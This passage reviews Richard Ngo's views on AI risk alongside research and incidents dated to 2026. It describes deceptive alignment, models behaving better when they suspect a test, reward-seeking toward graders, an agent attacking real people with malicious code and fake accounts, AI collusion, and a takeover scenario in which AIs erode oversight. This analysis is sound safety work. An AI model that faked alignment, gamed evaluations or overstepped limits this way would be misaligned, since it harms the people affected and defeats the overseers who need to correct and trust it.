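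Ngo and colleagues describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has learned to want R, but its trainers reward R*. If it cares only about the immediate future, it acts on R, and training corrects it. If it cares about the long run and understands its situation, it does what R* rewards throughout training. Training then doesn't correct its goal, and it can go back to pursuing R once deployed. This only works if the system already has a long-term goal and can tell training from deployment. Ngo conceded to Wiblin that this might be prevented if developers penalise deception often enough while a system is still bad at it. The system might then learn a strong goal of never deceiving humans, which "might actually get us quite a long way".

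Ngo worried most about people losing the ability to supervise AI at all, perhaps because an automated chief executive sends hundreds of emails a minute. The AI's behavior then depends on how the goals it learned earlier carry over to new situations. He distinguished goals about outcomes, such as making a lot of money, from constraints on how to reach them, such as not hurting anyone. Almost any large goal about outcomes gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Constraints get harder to maintain as a system becomes more capable, because it finds more ways around them.

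He used honesty as an example. A model might learn in training never to lie before it can mislead anyone by omission. Once it gains that ability, the rule it learned may not cover omission, because nothing in training required it to. He raised the same doubt about a model that learns not to lie in English and then learns French.

The French example is less worrying than it sounds, because desirable goals can generalise broadly too. Ngo and colleagues themselves point out that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. The main question is how precisely such goals generalise. A system that pursues money needs only one strategy that works, but its honesty has to hold up against every strategy it can find, and a determined search will tend to find the places where its idea of honesty differs from ours. The argument is therefore much stronger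 for systems that search hard for ways to achieve an outcome than for other systems.

### What models were doing by 2026

Ngo told Wiblin he didn't think there were very clear examples yet of deception, manipulation or models being aware of the context of their behaviour. He said language models could explain what a language model was, but didn't really use that knowledge when choosing their answers.

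That soon changed. The later version of his paper reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an agent it had run in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

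There is also evidence that models act on such knowledge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

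In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one change to one task, but the result is the pattern Ngo was worried about, in which a model behaves better when it has reason to think somebody is checking.

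An incident at AISI in July 2026 was more serious and fits his account less well. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

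Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model's attacks were not an honest mistake. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker results.

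Mythos 5 deceived people because doing so helped with a task, as Ngo had predicted. But it wasn't fooling its trainers to earn a reward, and it understood its own situation poorly, or at least selectively. The incident is better evidence for what he said about outcomes and constraints, because the goal of finishing the task carried over to the open internet but the limits on how to do it didn't. Anthropic reviewed several cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

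Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Both could be true, and the Fable 5.2 experiment makes it hard to dismiss test awareness, the less comforting explanation.

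*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, tested something closer to Ngo's claim about training. It examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, meaning whatever assigns the rewards. Behaviour alone can't show this, since a model might write code in the style its grader likes because it expects the user to like that style too. The researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader favoured one thing and the users or developers favoured another, then checked which preference the models followed.

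They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. More training made the problem worse here, which is direct evidence against the hope that bad goals will fade if developers keep training. The result doesn't establish how models behave after safety training, and siding with a grader is different from hiding things from it.

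### Reasons for calm

Wiblin asked for the best arguments that all of this was overblown. Ngo's main one was that most specific arguments about the future are wrong. He applied this to his own paper, which he had made as concrete as he could, and expected much of it to be wrong for that reason. He still thought the basic claim, that deception is useful in a very wide range of situations, was robust.

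Ngo was harder on the critics. He said people often call the risk too speculative to study, then casually offer their own solution with much less evidence than they had demanded for the problem. He concluded that nobody should be strongly confident of catastrophe or dismiss the field. That seems right, although detailed stories in which everything goes well are just as unreliable as other specific predictions.

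He was also somewhat reassured that language models could answer questions without seeming to pursue goals in the world. That supported the hope he had described on AXRP, that AI would become useful for safety research before it became dangerous. But he wasn't sure that the gap between answering and acting would last. GPT-3 had surprised him by producing sensible strategies when he asked what an AI should do in some situation, and he saw no barrier to later models carrying out such plans. The AI company Adept was already turning language models into assistants.

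The gap between answering questions and carrying out work has mostly closed. METR's time horizons measure agents that carry out work, and they support what Ngo said about task length. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Question-answering came first, but companies built agents from the same models within a few years, so this gave people little extra time.

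A listener suggested that even a very intelligent AI might not be dangerous by itself, because most human power comes from society. Ngo agreed that many weaker systems would be safer than a single inscrutable and far more capable one. But he saw no strong reason why a society of AIs would cooperate with humans when the AIs could cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

### Checking chips and training runs

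Ngo's governance team was trying to work out what an international agreement on AI would need in practice. Countries can't enforce a rule against risky training unless they can tell when someone breaks it, so he wanted people with technical backgrounds to look for things inspectors could verify.

One option was to build the checks into the chips. A chip might prove that it had been idle for the past couple of months, and so had not been used in a particular training run. More restrictive designs could prevent certain kinds of training. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, already charged customers extra to run many chips of some models in parallel, so hardware restrictions were at least possible. Ngo pointed out that people could get around the existing mechanisms, and that hardware wasn't his field.

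He also wanted ways to check training runs automatically. A company could show auditors its source code, but that would expose its secrets, and the auditors might have to read hundreds of thousands of lines. He hoped for software that could confirm a few facts about a run, such as how many parameters the model has, how long training lasts and which algorithms it uses. He was very unsure whether such checks would withstand a powerful actor determined to break them. They would help only if researchers knew which kinds of training tend to produce deception, so this part of governance depends on progress in alignment.

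Wiblin compared all this to controlling nuclear technology, and thought AI would be harder to control because chips are everywhere and keep getting cheaper. Ngo was more hopeful. Many people in the 1960s and 1970s despaired of nuclear treaties, yet the world "somehow muddled" through, and he thought a set of imperfect agreements might work for AI too. He meant only the largest training runs, which already cost millions of dollars and were hard to hide. He accepted that better algorithms would keep lowering the cost of building a model with given abilities.

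Judging by his own figures, the comparison has another weakness. He estimated that training a leading model cost $1 million to $10 million, while using it for a task cost about a cent, and that the computing power needed to train a model could run thousands of copies of it. Because a trained model is easy to copy, while each nuclear weapon needs its own scarce material, controls on training would have to work before the model exists.

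Progress on verification was slow at first. In an August 2023 conversation released later as *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), Wiblin said one of his main takeaways from work on governing computing power was that its experts hadn't solved the problem. Luisa Rodriguez, his co-host, was encouraged that AI governance in general now had concrete proposals. Jade Leung, who had led Ngo's team at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024. The checks AISI was publishing in 2026 were mostly tests of finished models. Such tests can show what a model does, but they can't reveal an undeclared training run, which the checks Ngo proposed were meant to do.

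### OpenAI's bet on experiments

Ngo said OpenAI was much more focused than most labs on building systems and seeing what happens. Its alignment team used human feedback and was also looking for ways to supervise work that people struggle to judge. Checking an AI's summary of a book, for example, means reading the book, so the team broke such tasks into pieces that people could evaluate more easily.

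Wiblin asked how OpenAI's strategy was most likely to fail. Ngo answered that its underlying assumption, that studying the biggest systems is the best way to make progress, could be wrong. He said the field might need more foundational theory, or more time to understand the models it already had. He thought of OpenAI's research as one part of a portfolio that also included more theoretical groups, and he didn't know which part would succeed.

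By 2026 the bet had run into a difficulty that Ngo had partly foreseen. Experiments on a model are much less informative if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Ngo had warned that finding out what models can do might become adversarial, because a model with its own goals could have reasons to hide an ability. Experiments are still worth doing, since AISI found out what Mythos 5 would do by running it.

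Debate was one of the two technical approaches that Ngo found most exciting. It addresses the problem of supervision by training AIs to criticise each other's behaviour and report misbehaviour. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, had worked out much of the theory, and OpenAI had begun experiments with models that write critiques. Ngo wanted to develop the approach as far as possible, but he expected the arguments to eventually become too hard for people to follow. Ngo and colleagues also warn that AIs might collude when developers use one to supervise another.

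Ngo was also enthusiastic about interpretability. He disliked having to reward a model for its behaviour without knowing what the reward changed inside it. He had told AXRP that he wasn't counting on interpretability to keep up with the largest models, so he was hoping for progress more than predicting it. When Wiblin asked what he would say to a sceptic, he replied that science is hard to predict and that researchers should keep going until they get stuck.

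They hadn't hit one by late 2026. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to look for test awareness, which a model can have without mentioning it. Such tools are useful because the reasons a model gives for its actions can be invalid, as Järviniemi and colleagues found. The audit still relied on another AI model to score the results.

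## The interviews after he left OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Ngo was willing to use a date for AGI from Ajeya Cotra. By his Manifold interview with Steve Hsu, published in April 2026, he doubted that such dates meant much. He had the same doubt about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

### Why he won't give a number

Ngo complains that nobody can say clearly enough what event they are predicting. Someone in 1500 who tried to predict the date of the industrial revolution wouldn't have known what to look for. Doom is just as hard to define. Some people define it as losing most of the resources humanity could ever have had, but most people might be perfectly happy with just the solar system. Others define it as everyone dying, and then disagree about whether people who upload their minds to a computer have died. Ngo thinks that understanding doom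 well enough to put a probability on it would take us about halfway to preventing it.

He also thinks people mostly announce their p(doom) or their timelines to persuade others. He would rather reach the few people who get curious when they hear that a research direction is interesting. He worried that listeners would find all this reassuring, and told them they shouldn't, because not knowing the probability of doom is no reason to think we're fine.

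Other researchers still find p(doom) useful. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* puts his p(doom) below 5% and divides it into five routes, including biological misuse and a military first strike with an unproven weapon. This breakdown partly answers Ngo, since people can at least argue about each route. But one of the five is that Dalrymple is wrong about AI being drawn towards wisdom, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate that probability reliably.

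Ngo would rather ask how likely the world is to stay normal, meaning that it changes less in the next few decades than it did in the last century. He thinks AGI, and especially superintelligence, would almost certainly rule that out. Things could then go well or badly, and he finds it very hard to say how likely either outcome is.

This put him at odds with Hsu, who prefers to call AGI a tail risk. Hsu compared it with nuclear energy, which brought great benefits and a new danger. He thinks even an optimist should admit some chance that people will lose control of a machine far cleverer than they are, and that this is enough to make delay wise. He wasn't claiming that the chance is small, but wanted an argument that would persuade generals and people at Davos, who would stop listening if he began with science fiction.

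Ngo replied that "tail risk" suggests a world that carries on as usual unless something unlikely happens. If the future will probably be very strange, he said, a small risk of extinction might be quite low on his list of priorities. He also thought the phrase encourages weak remedies, because people deal with small risks by adding another safeguard or two. To show how a watered-down message can go wrong, he gave the example of bioweapons, which many AI safety advocates emphasise because the danger is easy to understand. The natural response to terrorists with bioweapons is to concentrate power, he said, but that might be exactly the wrong response to AI takeover, since whatever takes over would find all the power in one place. He advised people to say what they believe and accept that some audiences will laugh.

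Hsu has the better case on delay. Extinction is irreversible, so it doesn't become a low priority just because many other things are uncertain. Extra time would also help people prepare for the rest of the strange future Ngo describes. Ngo's point about bioweapons is harder to answer, because it shows that a persuasive simplification can lead to the wrong policy.

### Running a company while people try to cheat it

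GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had made Ngo think things might get "pretty crazy within a decade". By 2026 he thought one part of the problem was taking longer than people had expected. He still expected AI to become able to handle longer tasks, but gradually, over the next 10 to 15 years.

The slow part is robustness, which Ngo links closely to autonomy. Someone running a company has to keep making sensible decisions over a month or a year, even while clever people are "trying to scam you out of your money". METR's measurements of task length hardly capture this, since self-contained software tasks don't usually involve an adversary.

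Anthropic has tried something very close to Ngo's example. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could find suppliers, but staff talked it into handing out discount codes, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. The Wall Street Journal hosted another version in its newsroom, where reporters used forged company documents and other tricks to get the stock for free. That business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

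These trials fit Ngo's view well, since the models learned to run a shop before they learned to resist customers trying to trick them. The trials are a year old, though, and models have improved enormously since. The weakness remained in March 2026, when Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) listed adversarial robustness among the challenges that nobody had fully solved. It also said that models become better aligned as they become more capable.

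Hsu suggested that the real obstacle was the lack of continual learning, since a model can't update its weights as it works. Ngo was wary of naming any single bottleneck. He said that humans seem to update their own weights overnight, yet get a lot done in a day before that happens. He expected hacky workarounds that slowly become more principled. He wouldn't be surprised if larger models simply turned out to be robust, but he saw no particular reason for this to happen with the next tenfold increase in computing power. In his essay *What just happened?* (2026), he wrote that he doesn't expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

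### Minds made of parts

Ngo's research starts from the claim that any intelligent agent is made up of many agents. He thinks of himself as a set of subagents that model different parts of the world, want different things and form alliances. This helps him explain why he procrastinates instead of going to bed. He hopes the same theory will cover societies and AI systems, whose personas might also compete for control.

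He told Manifold that game theory can't yet describe this, because it lacks a way to talk about goals that change and commitments that bind subagents together. An example from his writing shows the difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of what they want:

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

U_A is Alice's share of the cake, U_B is Bob's, and w is the weight on Alice. If w is more than one half, Alice gets the whole cake, and if it is less, Bob does. At exactly one half the merged agent has no preference about who gets it, so it picks whoever takes fewer resources to supply. Both then have a reason to lie about how much they need, and the loser has a reason to back out of the deal. A coin toss would be fairer, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

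Ngo takes this as a hint that the standard theory lacks a way for a coalition to keep respecting its members' separate interests once they have joined. The cake example is a little oversimplified, because the same formula can lead the merged agent to share if a second slice pleases Alice less than the first. But the problem with the coin toss and the incentive to lie would both remain.

His prediction to Hsu was about polarisation, in which groups whose interests were fairly well aligned can come into conflict and then oppose whatever the other side wants, as he thinks Republicans and Democrats do. He sees something similar in the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of a Nintendo character, in which training a model towards some values makes the opposite values easier to evoke.

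Emergent misalignment seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears for Ngo's theory that training a model for good values creates the bad ones. Ngo praised Owain Evans's work on the subject without tying it to his own theory. Evans, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This fits Ngo's theory, because narrow training turned a helpful model into something like its opposite. But the researchers also found the effect in a base model, which nobody had yet trained to be helpful. If Ngo is right, that model should have had much less of a bad side to bring out. It may instead have learned from human writing that people who do one kind of harm often do others.

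Ngo called the comparison between social conflict and AI a "loose analogy" that he hopes to make more precise. For now his work is closer to game theory than to interpretability, though he wants it to give interpretability researchers a better idea of what to look for. In the comments on the first essay in his 2026 series, also called *What just happened?*, one reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. But he conceded that some fields stay messy, and nobody can tell in advance whether this is one of them.

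### Two ways to get the theory wrong

His complaint about academic alignment research comes from his own ideas being at an early stage. A researcher with only a vague concept needs time to sharpen it, but a paper needs a clean formalism straight away, even if it's the wrong one. His examples were the cooperative scheme he had criticised on AXRP and OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. He found it hard to see how the OpenAI work would have led to much progress even if it had worked. He also called many evaluations shallow, because measuring what a model does is only a small part of understanding it.

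Some researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Windows on Theory falls between the two, arguing that alignment is improving but too slowly for the rising stakes. That view seems closest to the evidence so far, which includes successful fixes for measurable failures and the attacks by Mythos 5.

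Ngo is much more sympathetic to Eliezer Yudkowsky than to people who dismiss the risk. He thinks the core argument for being extremely careful when building something smarter than we are is solid, and that critics keep retreating from one bad reply to another. The argument has persuaded him to spend his career on the problem, but he doesn't think it is detailed enough to justify Yudkowsky's confidence. He attributes that confidence partly to selection, because anyone less sure would have given in to the critics long ago.

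He also thinks Yudkowsky makes a mistake about how to reason. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence E comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

The sum at the bottom runs over every hypothesis on the list. If the right one is missing, the rule still divides all the probability among the wrong ones. Ngo thinks the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, and that Yudkowsky acts too much as though he already has the full list. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something else", but can't easily say what evidence to expect if that is true. Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't need the details, because most goals a superintelligence might have would be bad for us. So the criticism gives him a reason to be less certain, but doesn't show that he is wrong.

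### Altman and the race between the labs

When Hsu defended Sam Altman as a fairly straight talker, Ngo said Altman has "a very earnest mode" and a Machiavellian one, and is so good at both that the switch shocks people. He stressed that he was going by public events, not inside knowledge. He is harsher in his essay, where he recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help safety by using up an "overhang", a stock of computing power that later advances could suddenly exploit. Ngo didn't question this until he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock. He thought the contradiction was too large for a change of mind to explain, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Partly clarifying his resignation message, Ngo has also written that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders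 was a significant factor in his departure, and that its safety policies were not.

Hsu thought that anyone who runs a large organisation has to be Machiavellian at times, even for good ends. Ngo partly agreed, but asked what standard should apply. Staff at OpenAI had argued about this in 2024, when it emerged that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Some said this was fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others replied that OpenAI wasn't trying to be one. Ngo would compare the heads of AI companies with generals or political leaders, who knowingly take on responsibility for huge numbers of people. The comparison seems fair as long as they say they are building something that will change the world. If they don't believe it, they are misleading their investors and the public.

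He described the leading labs as a sequence in which each took AGI more seriously than the last and claimed to care more about safety. He said that by measures such as safety effort per employee, each often did care more, but that taking AGI seriously also made it better at building AGI. When the documentary's makers asked which leader he would want to win the race, he leaned towards Demis Hassabis, whom he considers the most normal and least single-minded of them.

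*What just happened?* goes through the history in detail. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models partly because, he argued, safety research needed stronger ones. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, because they thought a model that looked things up would be more honest. One person on the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind by 2020, when he helped start its first large language model. He later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that was trained with human feedback and was important for the Gemini models.

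People dispute how much difference this made. Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo points to OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a small model trained this way to one more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes told him that the small model had probably overfitted to those raters, which weakens the comparison. A commenter on *What just happened?* objected more broadly that capabilities may be much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was always going to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that a better route was available.

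Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. He includes himself in the criticism. While rereading old debates, he found that he had voted down a post critical of AI companies because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was". This is a good reason to discount the praise he gave the company in 2022.

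His remedy draws heavily on virtue ethics, which judges people more by their character than by the results they expect. He wants researchers to act as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves, to say publicly what would change their minds, and to give up money or influence when integrity requires it. His interview with The Metagame, which has virtue ethics in its title, also covers cooperation, academic fraud and therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts. The episode's introduction suggests that such inner work and AI alignment "might secretly be the same project", an idea that fits his theory of subagents.

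A researcher from ACS, a group that studies agents composed of other agents, thought Ngo was underestimating the downsides. In early 2023 the group noticed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. The researcher wrote that nobody gives credit for that, and ACS had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo's readers pay attention to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo replied that he mostly hopes to influence a few leaders, who could make it easier for everyone else. That hope is reasonable, but his reply doesn't explain how someone who turns down power becomes a leader.

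In 2022 Ngo had hoped for AI that does alignment research, but he now worries that the same thing will happen with it. An automated alignment researcher is very similar to an automated capabilities researcher, so building one could speed up AI in general. He had shared this concern with Resolution, a research organisation that plans to automate alignment work, while it was considering him for a job. He accepted the job, although he had told Hsu that he hoped to stay independent indefinitely. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026) that Resolution then withdrew the offer because his political views might make it harder to hire others. It was concerned about his tweets and a politics curriculum whose topics include racial differences in IQ. Ngo defended open inquiry, and also said he should have thought much harder before accepting.

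### A pause, and who would control it

Ngo told Manifold that pausing AI development "sounds good" if somebody can find a good way to do it. He said the mechanism for a pause would hold a lot of power, so it mustn't be easy to corrupt, and he wished people would spend more time on that problem. He expects the public to grow more alarmed about AI regardless, and thinks the outcome depends largely on where that political will is directed. He focuses on less blunt measures himself. In his essay he says the movement to pause or stop AI excites him more than the rest of the alignment community does, because the movement's members have shown courage. But he doubts that they can reliably tell which strategies would push towards dictatorial levels of power.

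In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, proposed a milder measure than a pause. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words.

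Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

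Ngo's condition is useful here because a limit that labs can game does little to restrain them. Even with a better measure, someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Labs judging each other would share an interest in moving on, while a government judging them would gain the kind of power that Ngo worries about. An agreement would also have to include China to slow the whole field, and according to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple considers deals between the US and China to slow frontier AI dead.

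### Losing control through domestic politics

The documentary's makers asked Ngo for the most plausible doom scenario. His starts with a political conflict inside the United States or China. In America it would probably be Republicans against Democrats, and in China the Communist Party elite against everyone else. To resolve the conflict, people keep deploying AI more widely across the government and giving it more power. The systems can work alone for long periods and are better than humans at persuasion and hacking. They gradually reduce human oversight, weaken the government's cybersecurity and win over the officials around them.

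People may lose control gradually, as policies push humans out of the economy and copies of the AIs take over important institutions. Ngo thinks the outcome could vary widely, since the AIs might be kind but unwilling to trust humans, or they might be actively sadistic. In the bad cases he expects repression like a dictator's, perhaps with forced labour for jobs that the AIs can't yet automate. The AIs might eventually kill many people, or let them live without much power.

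The scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, which *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes as people handing over control through a series of steps that each make sense locally. Hsu, John Greer and Lei Huang also discuss that idea in *Machine God*, a Manifold episode about the film they made. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI wanting power, but the AIs in Ngo's scenario deceive people and seize power, so his version also depends on his earlier argument about how training produces such motives. The political half of the scenario is plausible even to someone who rejects that argument, since a government could use obedient AI to crush its opponents.

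He accepts that rivalry between America and China could lead to the same outcome, particularly if both come to believe that superintelligence will be decisive very quickly. But he thinks their interests don't clash deeply, because they aren't competing to colonise the world or to rule the same population, and each has serious problems at home. He suspects that America's internal divisions will be harder to overcome, but calls this a hypothesis.

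The weak point is that countries can race out of fear alone. If each thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, it doesn't much matter that neither wants the other's land. Two of Dalrymple's five routes to doom involve this kind of conflict: a first strike, and a clash between two strong, violent coalitions. The two dangers also make each other worse, because a government that feels threatened from abroad has an excuse to hand more power to AI at home.

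### Work and daily life after AGI

If no such disaster happens, Ngo can imagine most people's lives changing surprisingly little. Companies might spend their computing power on long-term research because it pays better than serving consumers. Power would shift towards whoever owns the data centres, and most of humanity might end up as far from the technological frontier, and as irrelevant to the global labour market, as he thinks much of Africa is now. People could lose most of their influence while their lives still felt normal. By default, though, he expects noticeable social change and some cures for diseases within five or ten years.

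Ngo is unsure how fast jobs will disappear, because many people already get paid for reasons other than the work they do. He calls this the sociopolitical economy, and includes jobs that the law requires, government contracts that are hard to cancel and companies that the state props up. He suspects it is very large and will gradually take over the rest of the economy, so there may be no sudden wave of unemployment. He admits he has no hard numbers. The argument also depends on employers and governments continuing to pay for such jobs when cutting them would save much more than it does now.

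Sabrina Halper's interview has a chapter on the same idea, according to the episode page on Metacast. Other chapters cover technology as an "inequality engine", AI as a tutor or a distraction, therapy, the decline of marriage and birth rates, and whether human augmentation could split people into different species.

Ngo said on Manifold that AI partners needn't replace human ones. Someone might have several AI partners as well as a human partner, and the AIs might help them find the human partner. Winning a real person's company could carry more status as it becomes rarer. He also thinks trust gives humans an advantage, because a very intelligent companion could fool you without your ever knowing.

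Ngo imagines a good future with layers, in which very strange things happen far out in space while Earth stays closer to normal. Some communities on Earth would live much as the Amish do today, so that nobody has to accept more change than they can stand. For this to work, the most capable minds would have to stay decent towards much weaker ones. Ngo compared this relationship to how humans treat animals and how elites treat everyone else, and he offered the elites as an example of what not to do.
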